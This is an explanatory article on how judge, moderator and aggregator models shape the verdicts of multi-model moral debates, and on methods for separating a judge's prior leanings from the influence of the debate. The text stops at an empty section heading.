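# How judge and moderator models shape the outcome of simulated moral debates

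## What does the judge, moderator or summariser do in a simulated debate?

In a simulated moral debate, language models argue for different answers to a moral question, usually over several rounds, until the system returns a conclusion. Researchers build these debates to bring out considerations that a single answer would miss, or to model how a committee might deliberate. Most designs add another model that reads the arguments and states the conclusion without arguing for an answer itself. Developers call this model a judge, moderator, summariser, aggregator or chair.

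In a simulated debate, two debaters might consider whether a nurse should report a colleague she saw give a patient the wrong dose. The patient was unharmed and won't find out unless someone tells her. The colleague is otherwise excellent and would probably lose his job if the error were reported. One debater argues that the nurse should report it because the patient has a right to know. The other argues that punishing honest mistakes leads staff to hide them. Each replies once, and then a judge reads the exchange and writes that the nurse should report the error.

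A single trained language model, called the base model, can play every role in a simulated debate, since only the prompt (the written instruction each speaker receives) distinguishes the speakers. A persona is the role a prompt gives a debater, such as an intensive-care nurse or a Kantian, who believes that duties such as honesty hold whatever the consequences. The transcript is the full text of the exchange. An arbiter model is any model that states the debate's conclusion, whatever its title. Strictly, a judge is an arbiter model that picks a winner or a verdict. A moderator decides who speaks and when the exchange ends, and may also state the result. A summariser reports or merges what the debaters said, often without any stated power to decide. Developers use these titles inconsistently, which is a large part of why it is difficult to say what each role does.

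A debate can also run without an arbiter model. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two models take turns giving a moral verdict, chosen from five labels, and the debate ends when their labels match. The debaters therefore reach the conclusion themselves. When a third model states the conclusion instead, the outcome depends on what that model is allowed to do.

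### Four powers

An arbiter model can hold any of four powers, alone or together.

1. Ending the debate. The model decides that the arguments have gone far enough. If it stops the nurse's case after the opening statements, nobody ever answers the point about hidden mistakes.
2. Picking a side. The model declares one debater right: report the error.
3. Writing a merged answer. The model composes a conclusion of its own from the material, for instance that the nurse should enter the error in an anonymous register, which neither debater proposed.
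4. Reporting what was said. The model sets down who held what, and leaves the question where the debaters left it.

A model that only reports on a debate leaves the conclusion to the debaters, but keeping it from judging is harder than it looks. *The Structured Debate Moderator*, a prompt recipe for university classes with human debaters, has a model synthesise the strongest arguments from both sides without naming a winner, so the model must decide which arguments are strongest. The recipe also has the model play devil's advocate when one side is winning too easily, which requires it to keep estimating who is winning.

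A role's name doesn't reliably indicate its powers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes prompts for a "Consensus Judge" and a "Moderator", whose powers are the reverse of what those names usually suggest. The judge only checks whether the debaters' answers amount to the same thing, and the moderator chooses the final answer when they do not.

### A judge under the name of moderator

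Many later systems copy the design in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). In its Multi-Agent Debate framework, two debaters argue against each other under a judge. The framework is meant to address what the paper calls degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer seldom produces a new idea when asked to reflect on it, even if the answer is wrong.

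A run begins with a prompt that gives both debaters the topic and states that they need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer. The affirmative side speaks first. The negative side follows, with a prompt stating that it disagrees. Both draw on the debate history so far, *H*. After both have spoken, the judge *J* reads *H* and returns "true" if it finds a correct solution there and "false" if it does not. Liang and colleagues call this the judge's discriminative mode.

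*J*<sub>d</sub>(*H*) = True or False

The debate ends if the judge answers "True" and continues for another round if it answers "False", up to a limit of three. If the debate reaches the limit without a solution, the judge switches to extractive mode and must draw a final answer *a* from the transcript.

*J*<sub>e</sub>(*H*) = *a*

In the discriminative mode, the judge ends the debate when it finds that a correct solution has emerged, which requires it to judge which solution is correct. The prompt opens with "You are a moderator" and closes with an instruction to evaluate both sides' answers and "decide which one is correct", so the moderator both ends the debate and picks the side. In the extractive mode, the judge must supply an answer even though it has three times found no correct solution. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which mode produced it.

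One published debate is about translating a Chinese sentence that literally refers to eating up an enemy division. The affirmative side proposed "eat up" and the negative side "eliminate". The judge found no clear preference after the first round, so the debate continued. The affirmative side then objected that "eliminate" loses the sense of devouring, and the negative side replied that in military language the verb describes complete destruction. The judge called the negative side's case more convincing and ended the debate. If the judge had ended it after the first round, the negative side would not have made that reply.

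Liang and colleagues tested the framework on ambiguous sentences of this kind and on 200 arithmetic questions with a built-in trap. They did not test it on moral questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 26% of the arithmetic questions correctly on its own and 37% with debate. Translation scores were higher when the judge could decide when to end the debate than when it had to extract an answer after a fixed number of rounds. Among the fixed lengths, a single round scored best.

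The choice of base model for the judge mattered less. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as both debaters, human raters gave the translations 3.69 out of 5 under a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge and 3.47 under the weaker Vicuna-13b; with Vicuna debaters, the scores were 3.25 and 3.20. The judge also tended to favour the debater that shared its base model. The judge's small effect may not carry over to moral debates, because a judge of translations can do no better than the better translation on offer. When the question is only whether to report the error, both answers are available from the start, so the result is whichever one the judge chooses.

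The labels become even less consistent when other developers rebuild the design. AgentScope's *Multi-Agent Debate*, a programming tutorial, describes the typical arrangement as several solvers and an aggregator that "collects and summarizes the answers". In the tutorial's code, a single model is named "Aggregator", is called a "moderator" in its prompt, and fills in an output form called "JudgeModel", whose two fields record whether the debate is finished and what the correct answer is. The code sets no round limit, so the debate lasts until this model declares it over. In the sample run, the debaters are asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle of three times its radius. One says four and the other says three. After one round, the Aggregator ends the debate and correctly announces four, which settles the disagreement rather than summarising it.

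### Merging by prompt

A model can also override its sources without choosing between sides at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, have several models, the proposers, answer a request independently, and an aggregator write a new answer from theirs. They stack this in layers. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is the original request and layer *i* contains *n* models *A*<sub>i,1</sub> to *A*<sub>i,n</sub>, then the layer's output is

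*y*<sub>i</sub> = ⊕<sub>j=1…n</sub> [*A*<sub>i,j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>)] + *x*<sub>1</sub>, with *x*<sub>i+1</sub> = *y*<sub>i</sub>

The plus sign means joining texts end to end. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Aggregate-and-Synthesize prompt, a fixed instruction placed around the *n* answers before they go to the next layer. In the last layer, a single model writes the response the user sees.

That prompt instructs the model to "synthesize these responses into a single, high-quality response" and not simply replicate the answers, since some of the information may be biased or incorrect. This is sensible advice for a question about a pop song, but in a moral debate it would allow the aggregator to overrule a debater. If the aggregator takes the Kantian's position for a mistake, it may leave it out, and the prompt doesn't require it to mention the omission.

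Wang and colleagues compared merging the proposers' answers with having the same kind of aggregator select the best one, and the merged answers did clearly better. They tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions on which a GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with a reference model's answer. They also swapped the aggregator while keeping the same six proposers, and the win rate ranged from 41.5% with the weakest aggregator to 61.3% with the strongest. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the translation debates, and neither study dealt with ethics, but the results are what one would expect if writing the answer gives a model more room to shape it than choosing one does.

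### The powers in current frameworks

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) is the clearest recent example of a judge used only to help end a debate, with no part in choosing the answer. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the debaters' positions align, from 0 to 1, and a statistical rule uses the scores to decide whether to stop. The stated purpose is to save computation.

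More often, the model that can end the debate also decides the answer. The chair in *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a simulation of a hospital department, can choose to operate now, order further tests first, give conservative care, postpone, or not yet decide. The last option sends the discussion back, for at most two rounds. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator that reads the question and the debaters' latest responses and returns either CONTINUE, or STOP with a final answer. They then tested the two powers separately. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that call for unstated steps of reasoning, the full moderator reached 72% accuracy with two debaters built on Llama-3.1-8B. When it only wrote the answer, after a fixed three rounds, accuracy was 62%. When it only chose the stopping point and a majority vote supplied the answer, accuracy was 66.2%. A system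 can therefore be good at deciding when to stop and bad at deciding the answer, or the reverse.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents the most explicit framework for picking a side, the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language (CHAL), which is designed for questions without a known answer. Debaters attack one another's claims, and an adjudicator rules on every challenge and its rebuttal. The adjudicator scores each side's argument on logic and on ethics, under a logical system and an ethical system that the user sets, and takes a weighted average of the two scores. Whichever side's total is higher by at least a set threshold wins, and if neither is, the point stays unresolved. A defender who loses must weaken the belief under attack.

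Giovannelli and Kent had an Empiricist persona debate a Supernaturalist persona on whether free will exists, ten times per setting. The Empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator weighed logic alone or logic and ethics together. The Supernaturalist came out ahead when the adjudicator weighed only deontological ethics, the ethics of duties, although the arguments were similar. The result shows that an adjudicator's criteria can change which side comes out ahead, but not how often this happens, because the study used one pair of personas, one base model (o4-mini) and a question of metaphysics rather than ethics.

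In *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), a model called the moderator merges the positions of three personas who debate a moral dilemma (the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party). The personas argue, reply and restate their positions. The moderator writes a synthesis, the personas ask for changes, and the moderator writes a second proposal to address those requests, which each persona accepts or rejects. In an earlier version, which had a fixed list of actions and no proposal from the moderator, 6% of debates ended in full agreement. With the second proposal, 78 of the 82 debates that reached a vote (95%) did.

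The debaters' vote is a check on the moderator that the aggregator in Mixture-of-Agents lacks, but it is limited because the personas vote on a single text and cannot propose a rival. Cooper and Velásquez also replaced the moderator's base model and found about the same rate of agreement. Another model can therefore win the votes too, but it may win them for a different proposal.

In ethics panels such as ADEPT, the most important power of a judge, moderator or summariser is reporting the debate, because a reader mainly wants to know what the panel favoured and why. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used ADEPT to have six personas debate who should get scarce ventilators.

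### Why ethics is harder than arithmetic

When questions have an answer key, researchers can check each of the arbiter model's answers against it. Hu and colleagues looked at questions on which at least one debater had given the correct answer by the time the moderator stopped the debate, and counted how often the moderator still returned a wrong one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this happened in 77 of 385 cases before the moderator was trained and in 15 of 351 afterward. The training also used the answer key. It rewarded the moderator for stopping when a correct answer was present and for returning that answer.

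Even with an answer key, a judge that ignores the debate and solves the problem correctly on its own gets full marks. Its verdict is still right, though, and the count shows the error when the judge's own solution is wrong and a debater's is correct.

Nobody can count correct verdicts in the nurse's case because, as Cooper and Velásquez observe, ethics has no experiment that could falsify a moral claim. Suppose the judge would have said "report the error" before either debater spoke. After the debate, it can still cite the patient's right to know, concede the danger of hidden mistakes and give the same verdict, which will read exactly like one that the debate produced. If the judge never weighed the arguments, there is no wrong answer to reveal it.

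Researchers can still make two comparisons without an answer key. They can ask the arbiter model the same question without a transcript to get its prior verdict, then check whether the debate changed it. They can also look for overrides, which are verdicts that differ from the position most debaters held at the end. Neither comparison shows who was right, because the debate may have given a judge good reason to keep its prior verdict, and an override may correct a mistaken majority. Still, there is some reason for suspicion, since *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models judging debates tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating.

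## How can one tell whether the verdict came from the debate or from the judge?

A judge's explanation reads the same whether the verdict came from the debate or from the judge, so researchers have to examine the verdict itself. They can compare it with the prior verdict and with the debaters' final positions. They can also change the judge or the transcript and see whether the verdict changes.

### Recording the prior verdict

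To get a prior verdict in the nurse's case, researchers give the judge the facts about the wrong dose and the same two options it will choose between after the debate. The wording should match the post-debate prompt, since otherwise a change in the verdict may come from the change in wording rather than the debate.

A single verdict can't show whether a debate changed the judge's answer, because the judge may answer differently when asked the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the model's own most common choice for that task. Some of this variation may come from a preference for whichever response is in a certain position, rather than from chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials. It took about 11 trials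 for a majority vote to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. The responses were deliberately close in quality and only two of the tasks concerned ethics, so the exact figures may not carry over to moral verdicts, but the same problem applies. If 14% of a judge's answers differ from its usual one without any debate, and 14% differ after a debate, the debate has had no measurable effect.

Rewording the question can also change the verdict. In Yagubyan's tests, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority choice in a quarter of the cases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) addresses this by putting each moral dilemma to a model in twelve framings and averaging the answers, coded as +1 (for) or −1 (against), with refusals and noncommittal answers left out. An average near +1 or −1 indicates a firm prior verdict, while one near 0 indicates that the answer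 depends on the phrasing.

If researchers record judges' verdicts before a debate, they can see how often the debate changes them and in which direction. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using factual claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

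Carro and colleagues planted a belief in some of the model judges through the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the conversation. Half of these judges received a true general belief about the topic and half a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with a false one. Both groups had moved slightly further toward their starting belief, which the overall figure does not show. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. Its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A planted belief may be harder to change than one acquired in training, since the judge may just be following its instructions.

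A judge that gives the same verdict before and after reading a debate has not necessarily ignored the debate, since it may have good reason to keep its verdict. To find out whether the debate affected the verdict, researchers have to change either the judge or the transcript.

### Changing the judge

In a judge swap, several models read the same transcript. If their verdicts differ more from each other than each model's own verdicts vary on repeated readings, the difference must come from the judges, because only the judge has changed. Carro and colleagues also ran this comparison without planted beliefs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered about 85% of the questions correctly before the debates. Afterward, GPT-5.2 answered 90% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 79%, although Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite statistically significant.

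Agreement between two judges is harder to interpret, because they might have given the same verdict without reading the transcript. Debates are therefore more useful for this test when the judges' prior verdicts differ. Suppose one judge's prior verdict is that the nurse should report the error, and another's is that she should not. If both favour reporting after reading the same transcript, the debate has probably changed the second judge's verdict. If neither verdict changes, the outcome depends on which judge is used.

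Judges can also agree on average while disagreeing about particular cases. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) reports three judge models' scores for the quality, rather than the moral verdicts, of the same 20 outputs, four from each of five methods. All three judges put unstructured debate last. GPT-4o gave its highest average to self-consistency, which takes the most common of one model's repeated answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 placed self-consistency second to last. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which studies moral arguments, likewise reports that two judge models agreed on whether a model's scores rose or fell, but only weakly on individual items. That much agreement may be enough to compare two debate designs, but not to rely on one judge's answer to the nurse.

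### Changing the transcript

Researchers can instead keep the same judge and change what it reads. The simplest change is to have the debaters swap sides, so that the model that argued for reporting the error now argues against it, and to reverse the order of the arguments.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, comes close to a full test of this on moral questions. It used 145 subjective questions, drawn mainly from collections of moral dilemmas. Four debater models argued both sides against one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. When the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, each question received 24 judgments, and Haiku's more common answer made up 84.5% of them on average. A judge choosing at random would average about 58%, because the more common answer always makes up at least half.

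Carro and colleagues suggest that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not record those beliefs. Another possible explanation is that one side had the better case whoever argued it, since some of the dilemmas came from a set with low ambiguity. Asking Haiku the same 145 questions without a transcript would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When the second debater could read the first debater's argument before replying, Haiku favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which concerns claims about Covid and the climate, found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge also depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. A verdict that changes with the order reflects neither the content of the arguments nor the judge's view of the question.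 Researchers can easily reverse the order when the debaters write simultaneously, but when the debaters take turns, the reordered replies would no longer make sense, so researchers have to run a new debate with the other side opening.

Another edit is to remove arguments. If the judge returns the same verdict without the winning side's main argument, that argument was not necessary to the result. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed arguments from debates about programming and logic problems. A proposer defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, removing every rebuttal left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

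The debate did influence these judges. They accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often when they heard both the proposer and the critic than when they heard the proposer alone. The critic's opening statement had this effect, and the rebuttals added nothing. Researchers therefore need to remove arguments one at a time to see which ones affect the verdict. In the nurse's debate, the verdict might reverse if they deleted the point about the patient's right to know, but not if they deleted the one about hidden mistakes.

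A harsher version of the test keeps each debater's stated position and deletes all the reasons. If the judge's verdicts stay the same, it is following the positions, or its own prior, rather than the reasons. Elasky and colleagues saw signs of this behaviour in the two pairings where debate did not help. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the proposer, 82% of its correct verdicts showed that it had checked the solution itself, compared with 31% when the transcript also included a critic. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement as testimony instead of checking whether the criticism was right.

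Finally, researchers can strengthen the weaker case, either by rewriting it or by giving it to a better debater. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues in effect did the second by rotating debaters. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, even though Haiku, the judge, usually kept to one answer per question. These results are compatible because a strong debater can win almost every debate on the judge's favoured side and some on the other. Haiku's preference was therefore strong, but a good debater could sometimes overcome it.

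If no improvement to a case changes the judge's verdict, the judge's prior becomes the more likely explanation, provided that the case did improve. A second model's opinion is an unreliable check on whether it did. Haiku was persuaded more often when debaters argued for positions they had favoured beforehand, but when GPT-5-chat compared arguments from the same debaters, it rated those that went against the debaters' own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

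### Counting overrides

If *N* debates end with a clear majority and the judge overrides it in *O* of them, the override rate is *O*/*N*.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, use the same rate for competition mathematics, where the majority is the most common of a model's 16 answers. They have an answer key, so they can count the overrides that replace a wrong answer with a right one (rescues, *R*) and those that replace a right answer with a wrong one (regressions, *D*). The change in accuracy is then

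Δ*A* = (*O*/*N*) × (*R*/*O* − *D*/*O*)

In a moral debate, nobody can count *R* or *D*, which leaves only the rate *O*/*N*. A high rate may mean that the judge corrects poor majorities or imposes its own view, while a low rate may mean that it defers to the debaters or agreed with them from the start. Grouping the debates by the judge's prior verdict removes some of this ambiguity.

The following figures are invented. Out of 100 debates with a clear majority, the judge's prior verdict agrees with the majority in 60 and disagrees in 40.

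| Judge's prior verdict | Debates | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Disagrees with the majority | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| All debates | 100 | 21 | 21% |

The judge almost never overrides a majority it already agreed with, but it overrides nearly half of those it disagreed with, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the debates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 24 to 56 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The overall rate of 21% averages over this difference, so on its own it could suggest that the judge usually defers to the debaters whatever its own view.

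The judge also responds to the debaters. In 22 of the 40 debates where its initial position differed from the majority's, it switched to the majority's position.

The overall rate also depends on how often the judge and the majority agree beforehand. If they had agreed in 90 of the 100 debates, the same judge would have had an overall rate of 9% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45%) and would have looked more deferential. One can therefore learn little about two systems' judges by comparing their overall override rates.

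### Weighing the majority against the prior

The table treats a majority of four to two like a unanimous panel. A simple logistic model takes the size of the majority into account. For a question with two possible answers, A and B,

logit *P*(A) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>(*s* − 1/2) + *b*<sub>2</sub>*p*

*P*(A) is the probability that the judge rules for A, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *P*(A)/(1 − *P*(A)). The variable *s* is the share of debaters who favour A at the end of the debate. The judge's prior verdict, *p*, is +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. The coefficient *b*<sub>1</sub> measures how strongly the verdict follows the debaters' positions, and *b*<sub>2</sub> measures how strongly it follows the prior verdict.

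Suppose that *b*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *b*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *b*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and that a panel of six ends four to two against A, so that *s* = 1/3. If the judge's prior favours A, the logit is 4 × (−1/6) + 1 = 0.33 and *P*(A) is 0.58, so the judge is more likely than not to rule for the minority. If the prior favours B, the logit is 4 × (−1/6) − 1 = −1.67 and *P*(A) is 0.16. If only one of the six debaters supports A and the prior favours A, *P*(A) is 0.42. A prior favouring A exactly offsets the majority against it when *s* = 1/4.

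The remaining coefficient, *b*<sub>0</sub>, covers any lean toward A that comes from neither source, such as a habit of choosing the first option listed or answering yes. Elasky and colleagues found similar leans when judges saw a proposed solution without arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept correct solutions, while the Qwen and Gemini judges in the pairings where debate helped were too ready to accept solutions in general.

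With enough real debates, researchers can estimate the coefficients by logistic regression. They need debates in which the majority and the prior differ, because otherwise the regression cannot separate *b*<sub>1</sub> from *b*<sub>2</sub>. They can also replace the prior's +1 or −1 with the average over several framings, so that a weak prior counts for less than a strong one. Even a large *b*<sub>1</sub> would not prove that the judge weighs arguments, since a judge that only counted the debaters on each side would have one too. Researchers can distinguish these two kinds of judge only by editing the transcript.

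### When the comparisons say little

Many debates, including the nurse's, have only two debaters, whose prompts assign them opposite sides. There is no majority to override, and *s* is always 1/2, so the term with *b*<sub>1</sub> vanishes. Researchers can still record the judge's prior verdict, swap the judge and edit the transcript.

A different problem arises when the debaters and the judge all run on the same base model. They probably share its leanings, so the majority will often reach the verdict the judge would have reached without the debate. The override rate will then be low whether or not the judge reads the debate. Only debates where the majority differs from the judge's prior verdict are informative, and in the invented example that is 40 of the 100. Researchers can create more such cases by giving debaters personas that reject the judge's prior verdict.

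If nobody recorded a model's prior, its first-round verdict may serve as a rough substitute, as long as the model gave it before seeing anyone else's. The first-round verdicts on everyday dilemmas in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* suggest this approach. A judge that shares its base model with only one debater may also favour that debater's writing. Separating this preference from a moral leaning requires a crossed design, in which every model judges every model's arguments.

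The debaters' final positions can also be misleading. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of seven models voted on candidate answers and were unanimous on 25% of them before any discussion. Almost all the disagreement disappeared after one round in which each model saw the others' votes and short excerpts of their reasoning. If moral debaters conform as quickly, a final majority of six to one may contain only one or two independent opinions, so researchers should keep the first-round positions too.

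An override can also be justified, because the majority may have argued badly. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a minority is right on questions with an answer key, mostly in science, mathematics and common sense. Three debaters split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone debater was right on 175. GPT-4o then read the debates and could overturn the majority. It did so in 164 of the split debates (24%), and was right in 70 and wrong in 94. Its overrides did more harm than good overall, but a rule against them would also have prevented the 70 correct ones.

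He and colleagues got better results from a small statistical classifier trained on features of the debates. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly. Its most useful features included how often debaters endorsed each side's reasoning and how many had switched sides without giving a substantive reason. Training it required an answer key, so nobody could build such a classifier for the nurse's question. But people can still examine how a majority formed before deciding whether the judge should have upheld it.

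### How the majority formed

The most developed attempt to measure this is *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, by Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2026). They ran debates in two settings without an answer key. In the city-planning debates, the debaters represented non-profits, private industry, public agencies and academia, based on interviews with stakeholders in Miami. In the political debates, they played named US senators and answered questions in the style of the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views. Many of these debates involve a conflict of values, such as whether to ban coastal development at the expense of economic growth, though they are not moral dilemmas. Pitre and colleagues also used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to compare their measures with correct answers. Each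 debate lasted until consensus or for at most five rounds, after which a moderator chose the result.

In the two settings without an answer key, debater *a* states a stance *x*<sub>a,t</sub> in each round *t*, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A judge model gives the reasoning in each message a score *q*<sub>a,t</sub> from 0 to 1. Pitre and colleagues compute four process measures for a debate with *n* debaters and *T* rounds.

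- Engagement is the average change of stance from one round to the next, weighted by the quality of the reasoning: Σ<sub>a</sub>Σ<sub>t≥2</sub> *q*<sub>a,t</sub> |*x*<sub>a,t</sub> − *x*<sub>a,t−1</sub>| / (*n*(*T* − 1)). If one of three debaters moves from −1 to +1 in the second and last round with a reasoning score of 0.8, and the others stay put, engagement is 1.6/3, or 0.53.
- Responsiveness reflects how often debaters move closer to the previous average of the others, again weighted by reasoning quality.
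- Influence asymmetry is 1 − *H*(*w*)/log *n*. A debater gains influence when others move toward its previous stance, *w* is the distribution of influence among the debaters, and *H* is its entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The measure is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one debater has all of it.
- Balance is (1 − *C*<sub>max</sub>/*C*<sub>total</sub>) × (1 − *V*/(*T* − 2)), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. *C*<sub>total</sub> is the total fall in disagreement, *C*<sub>max</sub> is the largest fall in one round, and *V* counts how often disagreement switches between rising and falling. A panel that reaches agreement all at once scores close to 0.

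They also measure whether any debater would still prefer to change its final stance and whether the debaters are more satisfied than they were at the start.

Pitre and colleagues checked the process measures by instructing debaters to misbehave in particular ways. When one debater dominated, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83% and the score for balance by 29%. When debaters refused to change their positions, engagement fell the most.

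People then compared pairs of debates and chose the one with the better deliberation. Choosing by the average of the process measures matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a judge model's score and 51% to 57%, barely better than chance, for whether the debaters reached consensus. The comparison somewhat favours the process measures because people were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which is nearly what those measures count.

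Votes can miss the same failures as consensus. In an example from Pitre and colleagues, three debaters first answer a sum with 20, 40 and 50, and 40 is correct. The debater with the right answer switches to 20 merely because another debater said so, and the third follows. A vote would record unanimous support for 20, with no sign of the error. On the MMLU-Pro questions where the initial majority was wrong, debates with high process scores recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. This supports the idea that a majority's weight should depend on how it formed, though the correlation does not show that better deliberation caused the recoveries.

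The measures still depend partly on a judge model, which produces the reasoning scores. In the debates about rubric-based scoring in *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), a debater's internal confidence tracked a judge model's rating of its reasoning about twice as closely when the debater was constructing an answer as when it was auditing one. A reasoning score may therefore mean different things for debaters with different roles.

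More importantly for the nurse's question, the process measures describe only the debaters, not the moderator. A debate can score well on all four even if the moderator returns its prior verdict. The measures are more useful when combined with the override rate. A judge may be right to override the majority if one debater dominated and the others followed without giving reasons. Overriding a majority after a balanced exchange is much harder to defend, especially if the judge does so mainly when the majority disagrees with its prior verdict.

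## Do the judge's own moral leanings decide the outcome?

How much a judge's moral leanings affect the outcome depends on how much models disagree beforehand and how likely each one is to keep its initial verdict after reading the debate. If every model's initial verdict were that the nurse should report the error, it would make little difference which of them judged the debate.

### How much models disagree

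Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured this disagreement on everyday conflicts in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They collected 3,272 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They kept the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate them. In each round, a model had to blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

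In the first round of the simultaneous debates, before any model had seen another's answer, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other person in 79% of the dilemmas in one set of debates and 85% in another. Claude did so in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed only the poster in roughly a third, far more often than the other two models.

When two models disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for at most four rounds. Their prompt included instructions to prioritize finding the correct verdict and not to change their answers just to reach consensus.

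| Pair | Agreed in round one | Never agreed | Dilemmas in which each model revised its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini began with different verdicts on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, at least 284 of those agreements were on its original verdict.

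The models also gave different kinds of reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy and constructive dialogue. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus.

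GPT-4.1 was much less stubborn when the models spoke in turn. In this second protocol, called round-robin, a later speaker reads the earlier verdicts before giving its first one. GPT-4.1 and Gemini then followed the earlier speakers closely, and Claude did so less. To separate these tendencies from a model's leaning, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which the score for verdict *v*, given by model *m* on dilemma *d*, is

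*θ*<sub>m,v</sub> + *φ*<sub>d,v</sub> + *α*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>v</sub> + *γ*<sub>m</sub>*n*<sub>v</sub> + *δ*<sub>m</sub>*k*<sub>v</sub>

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. The model's moral leaning is *θ*, its general preference for that verdict, and *φ* is the effect of the dilemma itself. Inertia, *α*, applies only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round (*r*<sub>v</sub> = 1). The last two terms measure conformity. In them, *n*<sub>v</sub> and *k*<sub>v</sub> are the number of times the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds and earlier in the current round, respectively. A model with a strong moral leaning can still conform.

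The study had no judge, so it can only indicate what a change of judge could do. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and two judges' prior verdicts differ in a share *d* of cases. In each of those cases, the debate favours one judge's prior verdict, and the judges still disagree afterwards only if the other judge keeps its own. If each judge keeps its prior verdict in a share *k* of the debates that favour the other side, replacing one judge with the other changes the result in *d* × *k* of all debates. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed on 46% of the dilemmas, so replacing one with the other would change up to 46% of the results if neither ever changed its verdict, and 23% if each changed its verdict in half the debates that favoured the other side.

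These figures are rough, because the real study had five verdicts, some of them similar, and used dilemmas that also divide people. *k* also can't be inferred from the revision rates, because a judge reads the whole exchange before giving a verdict. That makes it more like the last speaker in a round-robin debate than a debater defending an earlier answer. GPT-4.1 might therefore be a far more flexible judge than its six revisions suggest, and models in that position may even yield too readily to a majority.

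### From answering to judging

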